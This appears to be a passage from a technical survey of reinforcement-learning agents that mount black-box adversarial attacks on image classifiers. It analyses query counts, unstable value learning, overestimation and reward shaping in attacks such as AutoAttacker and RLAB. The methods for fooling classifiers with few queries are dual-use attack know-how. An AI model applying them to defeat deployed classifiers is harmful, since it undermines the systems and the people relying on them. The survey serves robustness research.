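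Only a comparison with another attack can reveal this kind of failure. In the first version of Domico and colleagues' paper, with an L2 limit of 0.5, one type of agent succeeded on 75.0% of images after training, but untrained agents succeeded on 59.1% because the acceptance rule let even random proposals make progress. Without that baseline, a reader might take a flat success rate of 59% as evidence of a competent agent.

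### AutoAttacker

*AutoAttacker* (Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2019), an early attack agent, ran into several of these problems. It was meant to use what it learned from querying one image when attacking the next. It used DDPG to attack an MNIST classifier with 99.2% test accuracy.

The agent's state was a list of 300 numbers covering the target class, the classifier's outputs, and features computed from the digit image. Including the target class lets one policy serve several targets, in place of a separate policy for each. Each action was a list of 784 continuous values, one per pixel, which the program added to the image. An episode ended on success or after 100 steps.

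In targeted attacks, the agent always had to turn a digit into the next one, such as a 1 into a 2. That covers only ten of the ninety possible pairs of source and target class. The agent learned while it attacked the test images, so the published success rates seem to include its early attempts.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues list their targeted results beside those of other attacks, including ZOO and *GenAttack* (2018). ZOO estimates the gradient from queries. GenAttack keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines the best ones and adds random changes.

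| Attack on MNIST | L-infinity limit | Success rate | Mean queries per success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ZOO, targeted | 0.3 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| GenAttack, targeted | 0.3 | 100% | 996 |
| AutoAttacker, targeted | 0.3 | 6% | 19 |
| AutoAttacker, targeted | 0.4 | 44% | 11 |
| AutoAttacker, untargeted | 0.4 | 73.4% | 55 |

AutoAttacker's low query counts leave out failed episodes. At a limit of 0.3, 100 images would include 94 failures at 100 queries each and six successes at 19 queries each. The total of 9,514 queries is about 1,590 per success, more than GenAttack needed. At 0.4 the figure falls to about 140, but that limit is looser and the attack still fails on more than half of the images.

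It is also unclear how much of the success came from the trained actor. In targeted attacks, the program added exploration noise that pushed the image towards a randomly chosen picture of the target digit, most strongly at the start of an episode. Where one picture was black and the other white, the first step's noise alone would change a pixel by 0.5 on average, which is more than either size limit. The paper doesn't report how often this noise would have succeeded without the actor.

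### The circle between actor and critic

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call their results preliminary. They based their explanations of what went wrong on observations from developing the agent and did not test these explanations in controlled experiments.

Their main concern was a vicious circle. After every query, the program trained the actor and the critic on one batch from the replay buffer, which they thought might make the networks overfit early. If the exploration noise was not varied enough, the queries returned similar results, and the buffer filled with similar actions. The critic then assigned these actions similar Q-values, and the actor could no longer use the critic's gradient to find changes that would help. The actor therefore kept producing similar actions, which made the next batches even less varied.

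Suppose every perturbation in the buffer changes two important pixels by about 0.10 each and earns a reward of about 0.2. If episodes ended after one step, a critic that output 0.2 for any perturbation would have almost no loss. But its gradient with respect to the perturbation would be zero, so the actor would never learn that raising one pixel by 0.4 and lowering the other by 0.4 fools the classifier.

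Matheron and colleagues showed experimentally that a flat critic can trap a DDPG actor, which makes part of this account more plausible. But their critic became flat because the reward was sparse. AutoAttacker's reward depended on the classifier's output for the target class at every step, so the same cause may not apply.

Frequent updates can't be the whole explanation either. Krone and colleagues update their critic 40 times and their actor 120 times per query, and their agent still attacks reliably. It starts with five random perturbations in its buffer, and its training objective favours varied actions, which may protect it from this feedback loop. However, its attacks are untargeted and it trains separately on each image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

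### High discount factors and the size penalty

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found their agent fairly robust to ordinary changes in its settings, with one exception. High discount factors, combined with the part of the reward that depended on the size of the action, could send the Q-values out of control and prevent convergence. They used a discount factor of 0.9 in their experiments and don't say how high it had to be to cause trouble. The reward that worked best for them was

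$$R = w_1 f_t(x') + w_4\max\Big(0,\ f_t(x')-\max_{k\neq t}f_k(x')\Big) + \frac{c}{w_5\|a\|_2},$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $t$ the target class, $a$ the action, $c$ a positive constant, and each $w$ a weight. The first two terms reward the agent for raising the target class's score and for getting it above all the others. The authors call the size term a penalty, but if the weights are positive, it is a bonus for small actions. Halving the size of an action doubles the bonus, and the bonus has no upper limit.

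A higher discount factor makes such a bonus count for more. A bonus of 1 on each of 100 steps is worth about 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 63 at 0.99. Very large Q-values could therefore come from either bootstrapping errors or very large rewards. Plotting the Q-values against the largest possible return couldn't show which is the cause here, because that return is infinite without a minimum action size.

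## Why value learning becomes unstable against a classifier

Some causes of instability affect deep reinforcement learning in general. Value estimates are learned from other value estimates, so they can keep growing, and the maximum in the Q-learning target biases them upward. Attacking a classifier adds more causes. The classifier's probabilities may barely move until the label suddenly changes, an action can consist of thousands of numbers, and each episode uses a new image.

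Researchers have tested few of these causes in attack agents. The best measurements come from Krone and colleagues, who varied the reward and the amount of exploration in their one-step agent and counted the queries. Most of the other evidence comes from video games, mathematics, or researchers' remarks about their own agents.

### Estimates that raise their own targets

The textbook example of divergence has only two states, A and B, and one weight, $w$. The estimated value of A is $w$ and that of B is $2w$. A has one action, which leads to B with a reward of zero. All later rewards are also zero, so both estimates are exactly right when $w = 0$.

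Suppose that $w$ starts at 10, the discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent updates only state A. The estimate for A is 10 and its training target is $0 + 0.9\times 20 = 18$, so the error is 8 and $w$ rises to 10.8. But this update also raises the estimate for B, from 20 to 21.6. The target for A is now 19.44 and the error is 8.64, so the update has made the error larger. In general,

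$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,w = 1.08\,w.$$

The weight grows by 8% per update, so it is about 2,200 times as large after 100 updates. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same growth still takes place, but over about 970 updates. A target network also slows the growth, but van Hasselt and colleagues point out that the weight still diverges. Between two copies, $w$ moves towards 1.8 times its value at the last copy, and the next copy raises the target again.

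$w$ grows if the discount factor is above 0.5 and shrinks if it is below. At a discount factor of 0, the target is always zero, so $w$ loses 10% of its value with every update.

Updating B would also stop the growth. If the episode ends after B with a reward of zero, the target for B is 0 and its estimate is $2w$. One update then cuts $w$ by 40%, because B's estimate depends on the weight twice as strongly as A's does. Updating each state once multiplies $w$ by $1.08\times 0.6\approx 0.65$, so learning converges. The weight grows only if A gets at least seven updates for every update of B. This can happen when an agent learns from a selection of stored steps, but not when it learns only from its current episodes, because it passes through B every time it leaves A.

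*Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview, explains that such divergence occurs because bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise a fixed objective. Unlike a classifier's training labels, the target changes when the weights change, and it can change faster than the estimate.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a fuller example that Leemon Baird published in 1995. Five outer states all lead to one inner state, and when training samples every state equally often, the weights grow without bound. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, later named the combination that causes this the "deadly triad": function approximation (using weights instead of a table), bootstrapping, and off-policy learning. According to the survey, any two of these are safe together. It gives the example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that used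 the first two but learned on-policy from games against itself.

The guarantee for on-policy training in *Reinforcement Learning* covers only linear functions, where the estimate is a weighted sum of features. Neural networks aren't linear, and *Learning to Play* (2026) refers to an example of on-policy training that diverges. Training an attack agent with PPO, an on-policy method, therefore makes divergence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

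*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that deep Q-networks combine all three elements. Kulkarni's agent and AutoAttacker do too. In the Atari experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues varied the three elements separately, using 336 combinations of settings on each of the 57 games. Plain Q-learning produced impossible Q-values in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after one step, but in 21% when the target included ten observed rewards before the first estimate. Replaying high-error steps more often, which moves the training data further from the agent's own behaviour, raised the share of runs with impossible Q-values from 52% to 77%.

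The share of plain Q-learning runs with impossible values rose from 53% for small networks to 67% for larger ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable, because a larger network can store values more independently, as a table does.

They also suggest why the values usually came back down. When they added a second trainable number $u$ to the two-state example, making the estimates $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$, the values grew at first and then returned to zero. A network has millions of weights, so its values may come back down in a similar way.

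The highest Q-value in the next state is the estimate most likely to go uncorrected in an attack agent, because the agent may never take the action it belongs to. Kulkarni's agent starts with an epsilon of 0.9, so with 196 blocks it takes the greedy action only about 10.5% of the time. For the other 89.5%, the target relies on an action whose result the agent doesn't observe. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) describes how a wrong Q-value can then persist even in a state that the agent visits often. Unlike a game-playing agent, which may return to that state later, an attack agent probably won't once it has moved on to another image.

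Successive states are also very similar in an attack. Changing one block of an MNIST digit alters four of its 784 pixels, so an update for the digit before the change will almost certainly shift the estimate for the digit after it. But similarity alone isn't enough to cause divergence. If B's estimate were $kw$ instead of $2w$, the weight would grow only when $\gamma k > 1$. B's estimate would have to be more than 1.11 times as large as A's at a discount factor of 0.9, or more than 1.01 times as large at 0.99.

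That may help explain why Tsingenopoulos and colleagues saw AutoAttacker's Q-values diverge only at high discount factors, although the agent's unlimited bonus for small actions is another possible reason. They ran no experiment to separate the two, so the role of the deadly triad in attack agents is still an inference.

Krone and colleagues avoid this cause entirely, because their one-step agent has no later estimates to bootstrap from.

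### The highest of many noisy estimates

Q-learning can also overstate values without any runaway growth. Suppose each of the 196 blocks in Kulkarni's design has a true value of 5 in the next state, and the network's estimates are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 196 estimates will average about 7.7, which is 2.7 too high. With ten actions, it would be about 1.5 too high.

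Taking the maximum biases the target upward, because an overestimated block is more likely to have the highest Q-value and an underestimated one rarely does. Bootstrapping then carries the excess back to earlier steps, where another maximum can add to it. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) describes how such errors accumulate. If each of the fourteen bootstrapped steps in a fifteen-step episode added an excess of 2.7, the estimate for the first step would be about 19 too high, while the largest return Kulkarni's agent can get is 10.

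A trained network probably wouldn't reach that figure, because its errors aren't independent. It computes all 196 Q-values from shared features, so many of them tend to be too high or too low together. If they all had the same error, taking the maximum wouldn't increase it. The excess also shrinks when one block is clearly better than the rest, since noise then rarely changes which estimate is highest.

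How small can the excess be? van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a lower limit for $m$ actions that are equally good. If the errors add up to zero and their average square is $C$, the maximum is too high by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

For 196 actions and $C = 1$, that is only 0.07. The overestimate is this small when one estimate is about 14 too low and the other 195 are each 0.07 too high. The figure of 2.7 therefore depends heavily on the errors being independent, but some overestimation is unavoidable under the theorem's conditions.

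Overestimation would be harmless if it raised every Q-value equally, but it tends to be uneven. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver compared a deep Q-network's estimates with the returns it obtained in six Atari games, and the estimates were consistently too high. In the two games with the most extreme estimates, the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began.

The games were deterministic, so random rewards can't explain the errors. An ordinary classifier is deterministic too, but an attack agent can still overestimate values if its network is inaccurate.

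A more flexible network doesn't necessarily help. In a smaller demonstration, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver fitted curves to exact values at a few points. A more flexible curve passed through every point but was further from the true values between them, and the overestimation got worse. Kulkarni's MNIST agent has over a thousand weights for every training digit, so it may well have the same problem on digits it hasn't seen.

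Overestimation also contributes to the runaway values described in the previous section. One of the variants that van Hasselt and colleagues tested on Atari reduced overestimation but still bootstrapped from the network it was training. It produced impossible values in 33% of runs, compared with 61% for plain Q-learning. Reducing overestimation therefore removed almost half of the cases, and the rest must have another cause.

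An actor can have the same problem, because training moves its action towards the critic's highest estimate. AutoAttacker uses the critic's gradient to adjust 784 pixel changes, which is the same calculation that a white-box attacker performs on a classifier. The actor may therefore find an adversarial perturbation against the critic, which produces a high estimate but has no effect on the attacked classifier.

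Krone and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this matters in a one-step agent, whose actor trains only against the critic between queries. Raising the number of actor updates per query from 20 to 120 cut the average number of queries from 120 to 107. At 160 updates the average was 108. They warn that too many updates train the actor on outdated information, but an increase of one query is too small to show any harm. Their agent tests each new perturbation on the real classifier, which soon reveals any error in the critic. Because the agent doesn't use bootstrapping, that error can't spread to other steps.

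Neither Kulkarni nor Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, whose agents have longer episodes, compare the network's estimates with the agent's real returns. Both agents probably overestimate their returns, because overestimation is so common elsewhere and because each has so many possible actions, but the published results don't show by how much.

### Confident classifiers

Classifiers usually compute a raw score $z_k$ for each class and convert these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

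$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Converting raw scores to probabilities hides progress when the classifier is confident. Suppose there are only two classes and a perturbation raises the wrong class's raw score by 0.1. The source class's probability falls by about 0.025 if it starts at 0.5, but by only about 0.00001 if it starts at 0.9999. The same change in raw scores produces a drop in probability about 2,500 times smaller in the second case.

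A larger change might lower the source class's probability from 0.9999 to 0.9995. A reward based on that probability, or on its logarithm, changes by only 0.0004. But if the runner-up gains the whole difference, its probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005. That fivefold increase is easy to miss on the ordinary scale, but it raises the logarithm of the runner-up's probability by 1.61.

Krone and colleagues' reward is the runner-up class's log-probability minus the source class's. The softmax denominator cancels in this subtraction, so the reward equals the difference between the raw scores, $z_k - z_y$, and recovers the information that the softmax hid.

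A weak signal slows learning and can also make the policy erratic. Suppose that one block would lower the source class's probability to 0.9995 and another would lower it to 0.9998. If the reward is the drop in probability, the two rewards differ by only 0.0003. When the network's estimates have errors of about 0.01, those errors will usually determine which block looks better, and each update may change which one that is. Taking the maximum over noisy estimates also overstates value most when the true values are nearly equal, as they are here.

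Krone and colleagues tested the effect of the logarithm on 200 CIFAR-10 images with three random seeds. Their agent averaged 107 queries per successful attack with the logarithm and 579 without it, and removing it lowered the success rate from 100% to 99%. This is the clearest measurement of any of these causes in an attack agent.

The experiment probably overstates the effect somewhat, because the agent's other settings were tuned with the logarithm in place and not retuned after it was removed. It also measures how many queries an attack needs, not how stable it is. An agent that needs five times as many queries but succeeds on 99% of images is slow, but it isn't unstable in any of the usual senses. It is reasonable to guess that saturated probabilities destabilise agents with longer episodes, but this experiment doesn't show that.

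Kulkarni's reward doesn't depend on the probabilities until the label changes, so saturation can't weaken it further. But the agent's state includes the probabilities. A move from 0.9999 to 0.9995 barely changes the network's input, so the state hardly shows that a block helped. Kulkarni doesn't report how confident the attacked classifiers were.

AutoAttacker may have had a different problem. Its reward includes the output for the target class, which starts close to zero in most targeted attacks. If that output is a probability, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0005 adds almost nothing to the reward. Shrinking the perturbation could easily add more, because the reward also includes a bonus for small perturbations. The agent would then learn to shrink its perturbations before it learned to make them effective.

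Logarithms also cause a problem when one agent attacks many images. In the earlier example of the cat picture, Krone and colleagues' reward started at −1.25. If the classifier is almost certain and the runner-up has a probability of one in a trillion, the reward starts at about −27.6. A shared network would have to fit rewards on both scales, and large errors on images the classifier is confident about could dominate its training. Krone and colleagues avoid this problem because they train a new agent for each image.

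### The jump when the label changes

A classifier's probabilities change smoothly as an image changes, but a tiny change can switch its label at the decision boundary, where two classes have the same score. In Kulkarni's design, that switch raises the step's reward from −0.1 to 10.

When a classifier has only two classes, attacking two nearly identical images with the same block can lower the source class's probability to 0.499 in one and 0.501 in the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for the first image and −0.1 for the second. If it can fool the classifier on its next step, the second attempt is still worth 8.9, only 1.1 less than the first. If it never succeeds on that image, the second attempt is worth −1, which is 11 less than the first.

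The jump in value is therefore largest while the policy is bad. A skilled agent that just misses the boundary can usually cross it on the next step, but an untrained agent often can't, so two nearly identical images can have very different values at the start of training.

Neural networks can represent sharp jumps, but they need enough examples on both sides to learn where the jump is. Until then, a network that can't distinguish two images on opposite sides of the jump will output something near the average of their values. If those values are 10 and −1, the average is 4.5, which is wrong by 5.5 for both images. Bootstrapping passes these errors back to the steps before the boundary.

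An unexpected success also has a large effect on training. Suppose the network outputs −1 for a step that turned out to be worth 10, and its estimates for the other 31 steps in the batch are off by 0.1. That step contributes $11^2 = 121$ to the total squared error, while the other 31 together contribute 0.31. The network will adjust mainly to that one image, which may disturb its estimates for other images.

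This account is inferred from the reward. Lowering the maximum reward makes the jump smaller, but it shrinks all differences in return by the same proportion, so the jump is just as steep relative to everything else the network has to learn. The account may therefore still fit Kulkarni's finding that success rates got worse with a maximum reward of 1.

A better test would compare this reward with one that rises gradually as the image approaches the boundary. The reward in Krone and colleagues' attack rises gradually and passes through zero exactly where the label changes. But removing the logarithm doesn't create a jump there, so their experiment can't serve as that test.

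Sudden changes in value also occur in other tasks, for example when a robot is one step away from falling. In an attack, though, the agent seeks out the boundary, and every successful episode crosses it. The problem should be worst when the classifier returns only the winning class. The agent then sees no change in the output until it crosses the boundary, unless the researcher gives it another measure of progress.

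### Thousands of numbers in one action

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that standard tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a simulated robot, rarely have more than 20 action dimensions. AutoAttacker has 784, one for each pixel. An agent that chooses a change for every value in a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

Random exploration becomes much less effective as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose that one direction of change would lower the margin fastest, and the agent tries a random perturbation of fixed length. In 20 dimensions, typically about 22% of that length lies along this direction, and it may raise or lower the margin. In 784 dimensions the share is about 3.6%, and in 3,072 about 1.8%. The rest of the perturbation has little effect on the margin. The agent also gets a single reward for the whole perturbation, which doesn't show which pixel changes helped.

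The critic has to extrapolate to any perturbation the agent hasn't tried. After 107 queries on a CIFAR-10 image, the buffer holds at most 107 different perturbations. These span at most 107 of the image's 3,072 dimensions, so the critic has no data in at least 2,965 independent directions. The actor still follows the critic's gradient in those directions, where it partly reflects the critic's random initial weights.

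Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that the task is simpler than you would expect from these numbers. An attack takes less planning than making a robot walk, since the order of the changes matters much less. They think this explains how AutoAttacker could learn from relatively little data. But they also think that with so many dimensions, noise can overwhelm the agent and keep it from ever finding a way to the target class. They offer both explanations as observations and didn't train agents with fewer dimensions for comparison.

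Krone and colleagues show that an agent can succeed even with a large number of action dimensions. Their actor chooses all 3,072 values and fools a standard classifier on every test image. However, they had to change the target entropy, the soft actor-critic setting that controls how random the perturbations are. Researchers usually set it to minus the number of action dimensions, here −3,072, but Krone and colleagues found that −3 worked better.

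The higher value makes the agent explore more widely. If the randomness is spread evenly over all values, the standard deviation of each one rises from about 0.09 to 0.24, before the program squeezes the perturbation into the size limit. The average number of queries fell from 306 to 107, and both versions succeeded on every test image. With a rule that researchers developed for robots with a few joints, the agent explores too little here. These results are direct evidence that exploration matters in a high-dimensional attack, although they don't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions.

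The attacked classifier may matter more than the number of dimensions. Krone and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. The agent still had 3,072 values to choose and the same size limit, but it succeeded on only 18% of 100 images, with an average of 1,117 queries per success. PGD, a strong white-box attack that repeatedly follows the classifier's gradient, also succeeded on 18%. Exact gradients didn't improve on the agent's result, so most of the failures probably had little to do with poor exploration. Many of these images may have no successful perturbation within the limit.

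### A new image in every episode

A game-playing agent encounters the same opening positions repeatedly, but an attack agent that trains on a collection of images starts each episode with a different image, which may need a different perturbation. The attack agent's value network has to fit all of these images with one set of weights.

Images differ widely in how hard they are to attack. When Krone and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, half of the successful attacks took no more than 66 queries, but the average was 239. The hardest 5% of images took 2,069 queries on average and accounted for roughly 40% of all queries. A shared agent would have to estimate values for easy and hard images together, even when nothing obvious in the picture distinguishes them.

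Suppose that half of the images in Kulkarni's design are so easy that the first change fools the classifier, and the other half are impossible to fool it with. The easy images have a value of 10 and the impossible ones a value of −1. Until the network learns to tell them apart, it will estimate about 4.5 for all of them. These errors affect the maximum over 196 blocks, which is used to update other estimates, so a mixture of images can make both overestimation and divergence more likely.

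The network has little time to learn from each image before the replay buffer discards its steps. When most attacks fail, Kulkarni's buffer covers only about 67 images, an average of fewer than seven per digit. The program draws 32 steps from the buffer after each image, so the steps of one failed episode are drawn about 32 times altogether before newer ones replace them. After that, later training can overwrite what the network learned about the image, a problem called interference.

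A new image in every episode also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a game-playing agent overestimates the value of a position, it tends to return there and correct its estimate. Kulkarni's agent gets at most fifteen steps on an image. If its estimate is still wrong after that, the correction has to come from other images that the network represents similarly.

Varied images also have advantages. *Learning to Play* warns that bootstrapping with function approximation can trap training in one area of the state space, and a steady supply of new images moves the agent out of areas it has already explored. This isn't always enough. AutoAttacker received a new digit in every episode, but Tsingenopoulos and colleagues still suspected that its buffer filled with similar actions.

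Variety among the images doesn't rule out learning either. Kulkarni's agent fooled the classifier on most of the MNIST digits it had not trained on, so one network can learn something useful about thousands of images. Krone and colleagues' agent is more reliable and handles one image at a time, but it also doesn't bootstrap, gets a more informative reward and is allowed many more queries. Any of these differences could explain why it is more reliable.

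A direct test would train the same agent on 10, 100 and 1,000 images, with the same total number of queries, and compare how its value errors and success rates develop. Neither Kulkarni nor Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran this test, so the effect of variety is inferred from how their agents work. Targeted attacks make learning across varied images even harder, because the best perturbation then also depends on the target class.

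## Changes to the reward, the actions and the update rule

A multi-step attack agent can fail for several reasons, and no single change addresses them all. For example, a more informative reward doesn't stop value estimates from growing, and a target network can't help an agent that never finds a successful attack. Researchers have therefore changed the agent's reward, its available actions and its update rule.

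### Paying for progress

Kulkarni's agent learns nothing from a change that brings an image closer to the decision boundary. Rewarding the agent with the target class's probability after every step could fix this, but the agent can then get more total reward by continuing than by finishing.

Suppose an agent has raised the target class to 0.4 while the source class is still at 0.45. If it hovers there, it earns 0.4 per step. At a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of these payments is worth

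$$0.4 + 0.9\times 0.4 + 0.9^2\times 0.4+\dots = \frac{0.4}{1-0.9} = 4,$$

and 100 steps are already worth almost 4. Success ends the episode, and the payments stop. If finishing pays $F$, then waiting one step before finishing is worth $0.4+0.9F$, which is more than $F$ whenever $F$ is below 4. An agent that knew the deadline would hover until the last step and then cross the boundary. It would spend its whole query budget on an image that it could have finished at once.

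AutoAttacker's reward has this form and includes no separate bonus for success. If the weights on the target class's output and on its lead were both 1, the agent would earn at most 2 for a success, plus the bonus for a small action, which it also receives while it waits.

Paying for the increase removes most of this incentive. If $p_t$ is the target class's probability after step $t$ and the reward is $p_t-p_{t-1}$, the intermediate values cancel at a discount factor of 1:

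$$(p_1-p_0)+(p_2-p_1)+\dots+(p_T-p_{T-1}) = p_T-p_0.$$

For probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.55, the rewards are 0.15, −0.05 and 0.40, which add up to the total improvement of 0.50. If the probability only fluctuates around the same value, the rewards cancel out.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards no longer cancel exactly. An agent that raises the probability by 0.2 and lowers it again on the next step gains $0.2-0.9\times 0.2=0.02$, although the image is no closer to the boundary.

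A difference reward also needs a bonus for success. Suppose the probability starts at 0.05. One policy always raises it to 0.45, just short of the boundary, so it earns 0.40 but never succeeds. Another succeeds on half of the images by raising the probability to 0.60 and leaves it at 0.05 on the rest, so it earns 0.275 on average. Without a bonus, the agent would maximize its reward by choosing the first policy.

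### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add a progress reward without changing which policy is best. The researcher assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as the probability of the best wrong class. On every step the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

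The formula discounts the next potential, so the intermediate terms cancel at any discount factor. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$.

Their theorem concerns discounted Markov decision processes. Adding a reward of this form preserves the set of optimal policies, whatever the potential. In the other direction, any other reward added to transitions may change the best policy unless the researcher makes further assumptions about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is harmless.)

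The remaining conditions concern the last term of the sum. In a task that never ends, this term approaches zero if the potential is bounded and the discount factor is below 1. In a task with episodes, the usual solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one. Any potential left in the final state would therefore stay in the return and reward an attack agent for near misses.

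In Kulkarni's design, suppose a change raises the probability of the most likely wrong class from 0.20 to 0.30. The shaped reward is $-0.1+0.9\times 0.30-0.20=-0.03$. A change that has no effect earns −0.12, so the agent can now distinguish the two before it ever succeeds. If a later change crosses the decision boundary when that probability is 0.45, the agent receives $10+0-0.45=9.55$. The potential must also drop to zero after an unsuccessful fifteenth step, so the agent still needs the step count in its state.

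With a negative potential, the shaped reward is positive on every step that an agent hovers, but hovering forever earns no more in total than succeeding immediately. Suppose the potential is the log-probability difference that Krone and colleagues use, and that it stands at −1.25. Staying there earns $0.9\times(-1.25)+1.25=0.125$ on every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 1.25. An agent that succeeds immediately receives the same 1.25 at once, because the potential rises to zero.

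The drawback of the guarantee is that all failed episodes that start from the same image get the same total shaping reward, however close to the boundary they end. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes this effect in tasks where only reaching a goal earns a reward, and its method gives up the guarantee to speed up learning.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that a learner with suitable initial Q-values makes the same updates as one that receives shaping rewards. Shaping can therefore help an agent find its first successes, but it doesn't remove the bias from taking a maximum or the instability that bootstrapping can cause.

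### Regions, patches and latent codes

An agent that alters whole regions has fewer choices to explore than one that sets every pixel. Kulkarni's agent alters blocks, and PatchAttack pastes textured patches over the picture. Krone and colleagues compute their ImageNet perturbations at 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarge them. For Inception-v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, the actor therefore has to choose 3,072 values instead of 268,203.

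Another way to shrink the search is to have the agent change a latent code, a short list of numbers that describes an image. An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. The classifier receives the decoded image. Training the autoencoder requires images but no queries. However, the agent can only reach images that the decoder can produce, and even an unchanged code usually produces a slightly different image from the original.

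The attack in *Black-box attacks on image classification model with advantage actor-critic algorithm in latent space* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2023) encodes images with a variational autoencoder and uses an actor-critic agent to search the codes for natural-looking adversarial examples. This description comes from *Query-Efficient Two-Phase Reinforcement Learning Framework for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma and Feng, 2025).

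### RLAB: adding and removing noise

RLAB narrows the agent's choice much further. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the agent decides how many patches to change but not which ones. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 12,544 patches of 2 by 2 pixels. At each step, the program tests how much adding noise to each patch, or removing it, would change the source class's probability. It then ranks the patches in two lists.

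The agent chooses how many patches from the top of the first list to add noise to, from one to eight, and a smaller number to restore from the second list. If it can restore none, it has only 36 possible actions. In the 2023 version, *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, the agent chose a single number $N$, and the program added noise to $N+1$ patches and removed it from $N$.

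Removing noise lets the agent correct earlier mistakes, which Kulkarni's agent can't do. Sarkar and colleagues present this as an alternative to a chess program's search. The agent takes back moves that turned out badly instead of looking many moves ahead. The agent's state contains the two rankings, the class probabilities and the L2 distance from the original over the last four steps. It learns with a dueling deep Q-network, which estimates the value of the state separately from the advantage of each action. After a successful attack, a cleanup procedure removes unnecessary noise.

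The reward is the increase in a quantity called probability dilution, divided by the increase in L2 distance. For an untargeted attack, dilution is

$$-\frac{1}{\log(1/p_y)}+\sum_k\frac{1}{\log(1/p_k)},$$

where $p_y$ is the source class's probability and the sum covers a chosen number of the next most likely classes. The agent gets paid for a change in dilution, so it can't profit from hovering.

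This formula strongly magnifies progress against a confident classifier, perhaps too strongly. With natural logarithms, the first term rises by about 8,000 when the source class's probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.9995, but by only 0.35 when it falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and one network has to fit both. The formula also divides by the change in distance, so the reward can grow without limit as that change approaches zero, and the published algorithm doesn't cap it.

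Sarkar and colleagues used 80% of the validation images to train the agent and the rest to test it. They allowed 3,500 queries per image and evaluated 1,000 ImageNet images. RLAB succeeded on every image in these tests:

| Test | RLAB, mean queries | Comparison, mean queries |
|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, untargeted | 178 | Square Attack, 401 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3, targeted | 180 | Square Attack, 1,112 |
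| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 60 | CG-Attack, 81.6 |

These counts seem to leave out most of the queries. The algorithm's 3,500-step limit equals the stated query budget, so Sarkar and colleagues probably count one query per step. But ranking the patches requires the classifier's output for every patch at each step. If each output counts as a query, 178 steps on ImageNet take over 2.2 million queries for the additions alone, and 60 steps on CIFAR-10, with 256 patches, take 15,360. Sarkar and colleagues argue that a graphics processor can compute these outputs in parallel. That saves time but wouldn't reduce the bill from a service that charges per image.

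Larger patches shrink the search but make the perturbation much bigger. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, an ImageNet picture has only 49. The average number of reported queries fell from 178 to 114, while the average L2 distance rose from 2.48 to 63.45.

It is hard to tell how much the agent contributes, because Sarkar and colleagues don't report a baseline that always adds noise to the top-ranked patch. The ranking already shows where the classifier is sensitive, so this fixed rule might do nearly as well as the agent.

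### Ma and Feng's two phases

Ma and Feng train deep Q-networks on latent codes, with a separate network for each class. The code has 20 numbers for an MNIST digit and 384 for a CIFAR-10 image. An action raises one number by a fixed amount, lowers it, or leaves it unchanged, which gives 60 actions on MNIST and 1,152 on CIFAR-10.

A latent code therefore doesn't always reduce the number of actions. Kulkarni's CIFAR-10 agent has 256 actions. In the earlier example of overestimation, increasing the number of actions from 196 to 1,152 would raise the average excess from 2.7 to about 3.3. In addition, a third of Ma and Feng's actions have no effect.

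In the first phase, the agent learns only to fool the classifier. Its reward is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus the highest value that probability has reached so far in the episode, plus a bonus for success (3 on CIFAR-10). The agent is therefore penalized at every step it stays below the earlier high. If the high is 0.40 and the probability falls to 0.30 for two steps, the agent receives −0.10 at both steps, whereas a reward based on the change from the previous step would penalize it only at the first.

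Ma and Feng's reward isn't potential-based shaping, because it penalizes the same shortfall repeatedly. The record could serve as a potential, however. According to *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the guarantee of potential-based shaping still holds if the potential uses the history of visited states.

The second phase adds a reward for keeping the image similar to the original, measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Ma and Feng argue that the two goals conflict and that combining them from the start makes training less stable.

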